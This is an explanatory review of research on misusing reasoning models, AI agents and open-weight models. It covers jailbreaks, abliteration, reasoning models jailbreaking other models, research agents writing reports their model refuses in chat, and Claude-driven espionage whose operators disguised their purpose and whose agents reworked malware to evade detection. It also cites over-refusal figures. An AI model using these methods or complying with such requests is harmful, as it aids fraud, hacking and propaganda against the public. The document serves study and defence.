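# Misuse of stronger reasoning models and open AI agents: jailbreaks, automated propaganda and countermeasures

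## What counts as misuse, and why do reasoning, agents and open weights matter?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as having a chatbot write fraudulent letters to pensioners. A chatbot that gives a pensioner wrong medical advice has malfunctioned, which calls for different remedies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sorts the misuse of general-purpose AI into four areas: scams and other crime, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.

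Much of the concern is about language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Since about 2024, developers have trained these models to reason before they answer and have built them into software that acts on a user's behalf. Over the same period, models that anyone can download have come close to the best that companies keep on their own servers. Each of these changes helps honest users but also affects what a model can do for someone who wants to deceive or attack.

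### The systems

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted every clue to fit that answer. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

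An agent is a model placed in software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. When a user asks for a dentist, a model in a chat window suggests how to find one, while an agent can open the websites of nearby practices, compare their free appointments with the user's calendar and book one. A deep research agent, such as Google's Gemini Deep Research, is a specialised version that plans a search, reads web pages and writes a long report with sources. Someone deciding whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump can get several pages on prices, subsidies and noise.

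Models also differ in how people get access to them. A hosted, or closed, model runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider can see, restrict or stop its use. Anyone who uses ChatGPT is using a hosted model. An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned) anyone can download, run and change. A law firm might run one on its own machine so that client files never leave the building. Either kind can reason and drive an agent. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

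Developers can't recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model if they later find a fault in it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an April update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from a single site. A site can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but the existing copies keep working.

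### Two layers of safeguard, and two ways past them

A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the term more narrowly, as only the technical measures developers use against users who try to get harmful information or actions out of a model.

Developers build one layer of safeguards into the model itself by rewarding it during training for declining harmful requests, so the tendency to refuse is stored in its weights. The other layer is outside the model and consists of filters that read requests and answers and block some of them, checks on who holds an account, and staff who close accounts that break the rules.

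When someone downloads a model, its refusals are the only safeguard built into the weights. The provider's filters run on its own servers. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights but can't make people use them, and Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable. There are no account checks because there is no account. The refusals are also less secure than on the provider's servers, because whoever has the weights can alter them.

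A jailbreak is input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block, without changing the model. One well-known type splits a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Tampering changes the model's weights or its hidden activations, the intermediate values a network computes while it works. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) covers both kinds of change. One form of tampering, abliteration, suppresses the internal signal associated with refusal.

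Jailbreaks threaten both hosted and open-weight models, but every attempt on a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, and a jailbreak that works today may fail after an update. Tampering with an open-weight model needs to succeed only once, because whoever does it can share the altered copy with people who could not have made it themselves, and the original developer cannot repair that copy. Some hosted models can be tampered with too, because their providers let customers train them further on their own examples, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers have removed safeguards this way.

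Researchers usually report the strength of either method as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attack gets a compliant answer. This rate depends heavily on what a study counts as compliance. If an answer opens with a warning and then supplies everything requested, one study may count it as a refusal and another as a successful attack, so rates from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

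### Capability, willingness and reach

In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together 30 specialists to discuss how language models might aid influence operations. These are coordinated attempts to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them, though the message itself may be true. The resulting report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023), predicted with high confidence that propagandists would find the models useful. Cheaper text would draw in more actors, and the models would help them write for audiences whose language and culture they knew badly. Campaigns would also be harder to spot, since a model can word every post differently.

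One question Goldstein and colleagues left open was which new abilities would emerge as a by-product of well-intentioned research, and their example was long-form persuasive argument. By late 2026, deep research agents write long, sourced reports on request, and the strongest models often complete software tasks on their own that would take a skilled person a day or more. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, and that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above that trend.

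The 2023 report also listed what a propagandist needs for an influence operation: a model that writes realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the message can influence. With small changes, this list can be applied to other kinds of misuse, using the terms capability, willingness and reach. Capability is what a model could contribute. Willingness is whether the model complies, and the term describes its behaviour without implying anything about a mind. Reach is whether the result has any effect in the world.

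In a hypothetical case, a mining company wants the people of a valley to approve a new pit in a local referendum, and it wants to hide that it is behind the campaign. It plans letters to the newspaper, comments from thirty made-up residents and a long study from a made-up institute.

Suppose first that the model is an old one. Its comments are believable, but its study becomes incoherent after two pages and puts the river on the wrong side of the village. The campaign fails because the model isn't capable enough, even though it complies with the company's requests and the company has an audience.

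If the model can write the study but is unwilling to invent residents, or if it is willing but the provider notices the pattern and closes the account, the company must pay human writers or look for another model. Propaganda is hard to stop this way. A letter in favour of a mine is ordinary in itself. The harm comes from concealing who is behind it, and a model that sees one letter at a time has little evidence of that.

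Finally, suppose the model writes everything, and writes it well. The company posts it from thirty new accounts that nobody follows, and the study sits on a website with no visitors. People in the valley vote as they would have anyway. Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, which is one reason why text that persuades people in an experiment may not persuade the public.

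In other areas, reach means working in practice. A cyberattack has to succeed against a real, defended system, and a weapon plan has to work with real materials and equipment, even when the people carrying it out have limited skill.

Reasoning, agents and open weights affect capability, willingness and reach in different ways. Better reasoning mostly raises capability. Open weights mostly affect willingness rather than capability, because anyone who has them can remove the model's refusals and run it without the outer safeguards. Agents affect all three. They carry out steps that a person would otherwise have to do, and they can contact people and publish content, which gives them some reach. They can also change willingness unintentionally. In *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), a model that refused a harmful request in chat wrote a structured report on it when it ran inside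 a deep research agent.

Evidence about one of the three is therefore little help in judging the others. A high score on a hard test shows capability, and a high attack success rate shows willingness, but neither shows that anybody has been harmed. Likewise, an absence of known victims may only mean that one of the three is missing for now.

### Uplift and the search-engine objection

Uplift is what a model adds to what a person could do without it, for example with a search engine. Even a capable model that complies with a harmful request may provide no meaningful uplift. The standard objection to alarm about misuse is that uplift must be small because models learned largely from public text. On this view, anything a would-be attacker could get from them was already on the web, and refusals mainly inconvenience honest users.

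This objection is partly right, since a screenshot of a chatbot explaining something dangerous proves very little until somebody checks what an hour of searching would have turned up. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) accept this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and define uplift relative to public tools. But they also say the objection could fail, because a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan.

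So the disagreement is about how much a model helps people beyond what the web already offers. Researchers can measure this by giving some people web access and others web access plus a model. Several groups have now done so, and their results at first seem to contradict each other.

| Trial | Task | Result with a model, compared with no model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and computer-based biology problems | Novices 4.16 times as accurate |
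| Hong and colleagues | Hands-on laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% of novices finished the core sequence, against 6.6% |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Simulated cyberattacks | Mostly no significant difference; up 18 percentage points for novices on the easiest attack |
| Gupta and colleagues | Planning attacks in four weapon domains | Confirmed material uplift in the radiological domain only |

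*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. The study tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, who had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. These results are strong evidence against the search-engine objection for questions that a person can answer at a desk.

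In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models on laboratory tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core steps, as did five of the 76 without. With so few finishers, the trial could easily miss a modest effect. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models did get further through most of the procedures, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often gave wrong answers on one design task.

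Findings in cybersecurity are closer to the laboratory result. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 157 people at the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without a model. On the easiest attack, novices gained 18 points from using a model, while technically trained participants gained 5. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which the researchers interpret as the model helping them get started through some mixture of basic skills and motivation.

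Gupta and colleagues show most directly why capability and uplift need separate measurements. Plans made with a model sometimes received instruction ratings comparable to an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain. They also distinguish between help with making a plan from scratch and help with revising an existing one, since a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

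The trials suggest that the objection is wrong about knowledge and planning, at least in biology, but has held up better for difficult tasks done by hand or against a live system. I would not rely on that second conclusion for long, because the laboratory and cyber trials used models from 2025, and the AI Security Institute's figures imply that the length of cyber tasks models can complete has doubled several times since then. The two trials also differ in their safeguards. Hong and colleagues used models without the usual safety filters, so their result mostly reflects capability. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI access ran into refusals, and two in five of those needed at least three further attempts, so that result reflects both the models' capability and their tendency to refuse.

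The baseline is also changing. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to avoid the AI summaries that Google now places above its search results. Web search without a model is becoming an artificial baseline. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights, the more relevant measure may be marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model can offer large uplift over a plain web search but almost none over a downloadable model released a month earlier. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each acceptable by this test, can still add up to a large increase in total risk.

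For propaganda, a model should be compared with hired writers, not a search engine, because the mining company could always have hired them. A model changes the price, the speed and the number of voices the company can maintain at once, and none of the four trials measures those.

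## What does better reasoning add to a misuser's means?

In RAND's cyber trial, almost nobody completed the harder attacks in the eight hours available, even with the leading chatbots of 2025. Some of the same researchers then gave those challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour and that the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they needed to step in only when a process hung.

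Part of the difference is that the models of April 2026 were better. Another part is that people in the trial had to try out the chatbot's suggestions and report back what went wrong, while the agent did this itself, which takes reasoning to do well.

### Planning, recovering and keeping track

Given only the aim of getting a mining company's pit approved, a model with little reasoning writes a letter to the newspaper and stops. A reasoning model can first work out what people in the valley worry about and which arguments would answer them. If the newspaper rejects a letter as too long, the model can shorten the next one. When a real resident replies that her well ran dry after the last drilling, it can respond to that point. It also keeps its invented personas consistent, so a made-up retired teacher still lives on the same street three weeks later.

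A stronger reasoning model can break a goal into steps, notice failure and try again, adapt to the person it is talking to, and follow a plan over a long time. Legitimate tasks such as planning a wedding require the same abilities.

Better reasoning matters most in long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attempt, the model finishes about 19% of the time. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it finishes about 44% of the time, without knowing anything more about the task.

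The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar test, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22.

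GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 differ in much more than reasoning, so the gap between them doesn't measure what reasoning contributes. Keeping the model the same and letting it work for longer is more informative. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, without levelling off and without any extra skill from the operator. Some of those tokens are used to read tool output, but the model has to reason about that output to benefit from it.

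Progress since then has been fast. The AI Security Institute reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Both started with access to a small, undefended network, whereas someone attacking a real company has to break in first and may be noticed.

### What people still did in real operations

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

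People chose the targets and built the software that handed out the tasks. They also had to misrepresent the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests. After that, they mainly approved steps such as moving from examining a network to breaking into it, using stolen passwords, and taking particular data. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its findings. Going through a stolen database took two to six hours of the model's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's.

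The estimate of 80 to 90 percent somewhat overstates what reasoning contributed. The software around the model tracked each attack's progress and combined the results of different sessions, so conventional programming helped keep the attacks to a plan. The model also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

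A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described criminals and a lone political activist, as well as state-linked groups, using similar methods. Anthropic links one group, which it calls GTG-20006, to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with Russian espionage. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI at every stage.

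This case shows most clearly how an attacker benefits when agents notice their own failures. When a security product recognised one of the group's malicious programs, agents repeatedly modified the program until the product no longer recognised it. Each new detection used to give defenders some time. Anthropic argues that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders produce them.

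The people behind GTG-20006 set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. For the deceptive emails, they mainly rewrote the agents' instructions when a workflow needed improving. They also didn't need the strongest models. Anthropic found Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models in these cyber operations, but none of its more capable Fable or Mythos models.

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes the report to mean that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. GTG-20006 is poor evidence for this, because its members were probably already skilled. The activist is better evidence, because one person used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records from a single campaign platform. Still, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it has no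 comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. The cases show that models did much of the work, but they don't show how well the attackers would have done without them.

### What controlled trials add

Trials with a comparison group address that question directly, but most of them tested people using chatbots. In the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technically trained participants 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant. The later result with Claude Code suggests that much of the difficulty came from having a person relay everything between the chatbot and the target, but it doesn't prove this because the models had also changed. Sperisen and colleagues note that their challenges had no active defenders, and that AI may be helping defenders too.

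People are harder to replace in laboratory work. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post by a co-author of the 153-person laboratory trial for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benefit in the laboratory was much smaller. Hong and colleagues saw the clearest sign of one in growing cells, where the models could give people usable step-by-step instructions. At this task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success narrowly missed statistical significance. Heavy users of the models did no better at the task than light users, and over the eight weeks participants came to think the models were helping them less.

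Trials of written planning, which needs no laboratory skill, have shown larger effects. Gupta and colleagues, comparing earlier studies, list a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts got no significant uplift from Claude 3. They also list uplift of 2.53 times with the later Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The trials differed in design, so the increase can't be attributed to the models alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, such results contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Refusals did little to stop the novices in Zhang and colleagues' own study, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models.

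The newest trial has a null result, but the evidence is weak. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model, in a planning task on a dangerous virus. The trial had only 20 participants, and one of them earned about 85% of the Kimi group's combined score. Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial is too small to support such a firm conclusion. Comparing two models is also more useful for estimating the marginal risk of releasing one of them than for measuring what either adds to a web search.

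*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, also suggests that models help more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. The cyber results extend that pattern. When a whole task happens on a computer, an agent can take over the steps at which an unskilled person would fail. Influence operations are also digital until the last step, when people have to read the result and believe it.

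### Reasoning models against other models' refusals

Reasoning models can also use their ability to adapt to a respondent against other models. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025 preprint, published in *Nature Communications* in February 2026), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver had four reasoning models try to talk nine target models out of refusing 70 harmful requests in seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. Each attacking model received its instructions once and then held a ten-turn conversation with each target, without further human help. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and a 5 required guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

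The headline attack success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests counted as broken. Each request was tested on all 36 pairings of four attackers and nine targets, and it counted as broken if any pairing produced a score of 5. This way of counting can turn a modest success rate per pairing into a very high overall rate. If every pairing had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the 36 would succeed about 98% of the time.

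| Role | Model | Share of the 70 requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 12.86% |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Target | GPT-4o | 61.43% |
| Target | o4-mini | 34.29% |
| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86% |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |

A request also counts toward an individual model's rate even if the attack succeeded in only one pairing of attacker and target. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 63 of the 70 requests against at least one of the nine targets, and Claude 4 Sonnet complied with two requests from at least one of the four attackers. Among single replies, a score of 5 was rare, ranging from 2.31% of replies in the drugs category to 7.89% in the cybercrime category.

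The 97.14% roughly describes the situation of someone who wants a harmful answer and doesn't care which model provides it. The 2.86% is more relevant to Anthropic, which wanted to know how well Claude 4 Sonnet resisted jailbreaks.

The control condition shows that the conversations made the targets more likely to comply. When the researchers put the 70 requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant one, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring answer to only 4.28% of them. The published version adds a control for reasoning, in which the attacker was DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it answers. Only four of 900 replies scored a 5. DeepSeek developed R1 from the same base model, so the comparison between R1 and V3 as attackers is fairly close.

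However, as an attacker, the reasoning model Qwen3 235B got a lower average harm score (0.55) than DeepSeek-V3 (0.885). It often revealed its goal and sometimes confused its role with the target's. Reasoning clearly helped the successful attackers, but not every reasoning model was a good attacker. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately by one of the two measures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge.

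Hagendorff and colleagues call the wider pattern an "alignment regression", in which more capable models wear down the safeguards of others. They also tried a possible remedy in a small test with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. When they attached a fixed safety instruction to every message the targets received, only five of 900 messages produced a top-scoring answer. They did not test how much the instruction would hinder honest users.

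### How the models of 2026 fare

Newer models resist most automated attacks, but they haven't improved steadily. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The attacks that all three models faced succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest. Franco switched to a newer attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

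Attacks that adapted to the target's replies succeeded far more often than fixed templates, which worked in at most 0.17% of attempts on the two models tested with them. Although the success rates were low, the tests produced between 620 and 1,315 confirmed harmful answers per model, with no human expert involved.

Success also depends heavily on the subject. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5 and Grok 4.20 could get each other, and second copies of themselves, to write persuasive essays for six false claims. Creationist essays appeared in 53 of 90 conversations, and Holocaust denial essays in one. Averaged over the claims, success ranged from 0% for Grok against itself to 65% for Opus against itself. Some attempts failed because the attacking model declined to take part.

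As a target, Opus 4.7 complied about half the time, although Claude 4 Sonnet had been the most resistant model in the Hagendorff study. An essay against evolution is much less dangerous than instructions for a weapon, and developers may well train their models to refuse it less firmly. This is a bad sign for efforts to prevent influence operations, because most propaganda is closer to the essay than to weapon instructions.

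### Reasoning as a defence

Reasoning can also help a model decide what to refuse. If a parent asks how many iron tablets would be dangerous for a two-year-old, a model that reacts only to the words may refuse. One that first works through its rules can recognise that the question is about protecting a child, answer it, and tell the parent to call a poison centre.

Developers train models to do this with a method called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a strong reasoning model, the teacher, receives a request and the relevant safety rules, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developers then remove the rules and train another model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the relevant rule without seeing it. Larger teacher models showed stronger safety capability, which supports the idea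 that better reasoners can apply rules better.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests two safety-training methods for reasoning models on a small model with seven billion parameters. With either method, the model refused every harmful request that was stated openly, but it was less reliable when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and to 36.4% with the other. Everyday users would meet fewer refusals than this, because the harmless requests in the test were designed to resemble harmful ones. Even so, much of the apparent gain in safety came from refusing more requests overall, whether harmful or not.

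A model may also recognise a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) recounts earlier findings that the safety training of ordinary chat models can be shallow. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports something similar in several reasoning models with incomplete safety training. Their internal signal for refusal stayed strong during most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. Attackers can exploit long reasoning as well. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers used it to get past the refusals of major commercial models, succeeding more than 80% of the time in some tests.

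In the Hagendorff study, too, two target models complied with almost the same share of requests, although OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before it answers and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Reasoning seems to improve refusals only where a developer has trained for that specifically and well, whereas planning and persistence improve with ordinary progress in capability.

That difference favours the attacker, who can combine models. Franco ran the attacks with open-weight models that no longer refused, so the targets' safety training had no effect on the attacker's side. A well-trained hosted model still hinders a misuser, who needs more attempts or has to switch to a weaker model. If the best open-weight models are less than a year behind, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, that weaker model is roughly as good as the best one was a year earlier.

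## Why do research agents write reports that the same model would refuse in chat?

A model that refuses a request in chat often carries it out inside an agent, so a misuser may not need to switch models. In *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) put 313 harmful requests to QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, and it complied with 7% of them. When they ran the same model inside WebThinker, an open-source deep research agent, it complied with 49% of the same requests.

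### Where a refusal could happen

A deep research agent usually uses one model in several roles in turn. For a report on heat pumps, the planner breaks the question into parts such as prices and subsidies. The web explorer searches for each part, reads pages and makes notes. The writer turns the notes into sections, and the editor checks the draft for gaps, which can start another round of searching.

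The model could refuse at any of these points. Suppose someone asks for a report on how to defraud pensioners by email. The planner has the whole request, so it is well placed to refuse, and refusing would normally end the job. But it is instructed to write a research plan, which doesn't include any fraudulent emails.

The web explorer may get only a question about how banks word their security notices. A journalist could ask the same thing, so there is little reason to refuse it. If the model does refuse, the agent can try a different search.

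The writer works from all the collected notes, which make the purpose easier to recognise. By then, though, the model's task is to turn research into a section, and it has not refused any earlier step. The editor receives a finished draft, so if it refuses, the user may still get a rougher report.

### Roles, tasks and tools

Chen and colleagues tested how much of the change comes from the role and how much from the task. The model complied with about 10% of requests when asked directly. Adding a description of a role, such as planner or web explorer, raised this to between 13% and 22%. When the researchers instead gave each role a concrete task based on the harmful request, compliance ranged from 51% for the planner to 76% for the writer.

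Some of that increase may be harmless. A task that comes from a harmful request can be much milder than the request itself, like the question about security notices, and a model that carries it out isn't necessarily making a mistake. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the increase comes from milder tasks and how much from the model being less likely to refuse harmful ones.

Another experiment added the parts of the agent to QwQ-32B one at a time, with a second model judging whether it had complied. Compliance rose from 7% for the model alone to 16% with a role description, 19% when web access was added, and 23% when long examples were added too. The full agent reached 42%, so running the job as a series of steps also seems to raise compliance. Removing web access from the full agent left compliance about the same but made the reports less harmful, so web access mostly added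 to the model's capability and had little effect on its willingness.

Tests of simpler agents also suggest that being told it is an agent affects a model's refusals less than being given tools. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) presented the same harmful tasks to eight open-weight models in several ways. Agent instructions without tools changed refusal rates by at most about 8 percentage points, usually upwards. Showing the models the relevant tools lowered refusal rates in all eight, even when the researchers asked for an answer in words. When they asked the models to use the tools, refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 points lower than in chat. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 94% to 10%.

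*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) looked only at requests that a model had already refused in chat. Across five open-weight models, 10% to 52% of these requests led to an unsafe action when tools were available, such as retrieving protected data or bypassing a required approval. The model with the lowest figure used a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those uses was unsafe, so its low figure is not a sign of particular care. Part of the gap between chat and tool use may come from a slight difference in wording, because only the tool versions of the requests named a tool.

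### What probes of the model show

The model may no longer detect the harm once the request is spread over several steps. Chen and colleagues tested this explanation with linear probes, which are simple classifiers for a model's hidden activations.

A bank could build something similar from two numbers, income and debt. It would plot past customers on a chart and draw the straight line that best separates those who repaid from those who didn't. The side of the line a new customer fell on would give the prediction, and the distance from the line would show how clear-cut it was. A linear probe does this with thousands of numbers from inside the model. One of the probes separated cases where the model refused from those where it complied, and was right 89% of the time on new examples. The other separated harmful from harmless material and was right 91% of the time.

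Role descriptions moved the model's activations slightly away from the refusal side, and concrete tasks moved them to the compliance side. The harm probe gave roughly neutral readings for the web explorer during the research, but consistently classified the material as harmful at the writing stage. The refusal probe stayed on the compliance side. The activations still carried information that the material was harmful, but this no longer led to a refusal.

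This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers trained the probes mostly on ordinary requests and replies, so the readings may be less accurate on long research notes. And a probe can detect a signal without showing that it affects behaviour. To test the effect, Chen and colleagues subtracted the refusal signal while the agent worked, and the share of responses judged compliant rose from 8% to 32%. This shows that the signal influences refusal, but to show that agents comply because the signal is weak, one would have to restore it and see whether the refusals return.

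Gupta, Saha and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of their five tool-using models. Restoring it to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe actions, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped using tools altogether, not because it used them more safely. A weakened refusal signal is therefore only part of the explanation.

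In separate work, Rodríguez and colleagues could also read a request's harmfulness from the model's activations about as well when the model had tools as in chat. But with tools, this harm signal had to be much stronger before the model refused.

Training a model to search can weaken refusals further. In *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025), a model with seven billion parameters gave harmful answers to 14% of the same 313 requests on its own and to 27% as a search agent. After training that rewarded only correct answers to factual questions, the figure was 36%. The agent searched only an offline copy of Wikipedia from 2018. A version with 14 billion parameters, however, showed almost no difference between the model and the agent. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that a model did substantially more harm when it searched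 before it had a chance to refuse than when it searched afterwards.

### How far to trust the numbers

The jump from 7% to 49% was measured with a crude test. The test counted a response as compliant if it contained none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals, which includes everyday wording such as "I must" and "I do not". It therefore counts a dangerous report as a refusal if the report uses any of these phrases, and it counts vague, useless reports without them as successes.

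The results change a great deal when a judge model, rather than the phrase list, scores the responses. With Qwen2.5-72B inside the agent, compliance was 77% by the phrase list and 10% by the judge. With WebThinker's own model, it was 52% by the phrase list and 63% by the judge. The judge's figures also differ between experiments. For QwQ-32B in WebThinker, on the same 313 requests, the paper gives 42% in its main comparison and 8% as the baseline for the experiment that subtracted the refusal signal. The gap between those two baselines is larger than the effect of the experiment.

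Human readers are the best check available, and experts who read the agent's 313 reports counted 54% as compliant, while a judge model counted 36%. So it's fairly safe to say that this agent weakened QwQ-32B's refusals, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also unclear how far the result applies to current models, since Chen and colleagues worked mainly with small open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. When they put the newer GPT-5.4 into WebThinker, judged compliance rose only from 0% to 10%.

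The researchers also tested two deliberate attacks. One disguises the purpose of a request, and the other interferes with the agent's plan. With QwQ-32B, the more effective attack raised judged compliance to 95%.

### Grading a long report

Even a perfect count of refusals would miss most of what matters about a research report. Harmful instructions can look thorough and still fail because of one error, just as a ten-page bread recipe can fail because it gives the wrong oven temperature. An accurate report may also provide no uplift.

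Chen and colleagues therefore built a measure called DeepREJECT:

Score = R × W × (K + F) / 2

R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. W is the danger of the request, from 0 to 5. K is the value of the knowledge in the report, and F is how far the report serves the user's harmful aim, both from 0 to 1. If R is 1, W is 4, K is 0.8 and F is 0.6, the result is 2.8.

QwQ-32B scored 0.01 on its own and 2.31 inside WebThinker. Human experts gave the agent's reports a similar average, 2.12, but the scores for individual reports agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.65). GPT-5.4 scored 1.69 on its own, which is odd because the judge had counted none of its answers as compliant, and a refusal should score 0. It may have given cautious, partial answers that count as refusals under one measure but not the other. The agent raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.30, compared with 2.30 for QwQ-32B.

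Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, try to measure accuracy and uplift more directly. Their method draws up a checklist of what a workable answer would need and caps the score if an essential item is missing. It also searches the web for the report's main technical claims, to see whether they are easy to find and how hard they would be to combine. This comes closer to what an expert would do, and is much faster than the experts in the study, who needed about an hour and a half per answer.

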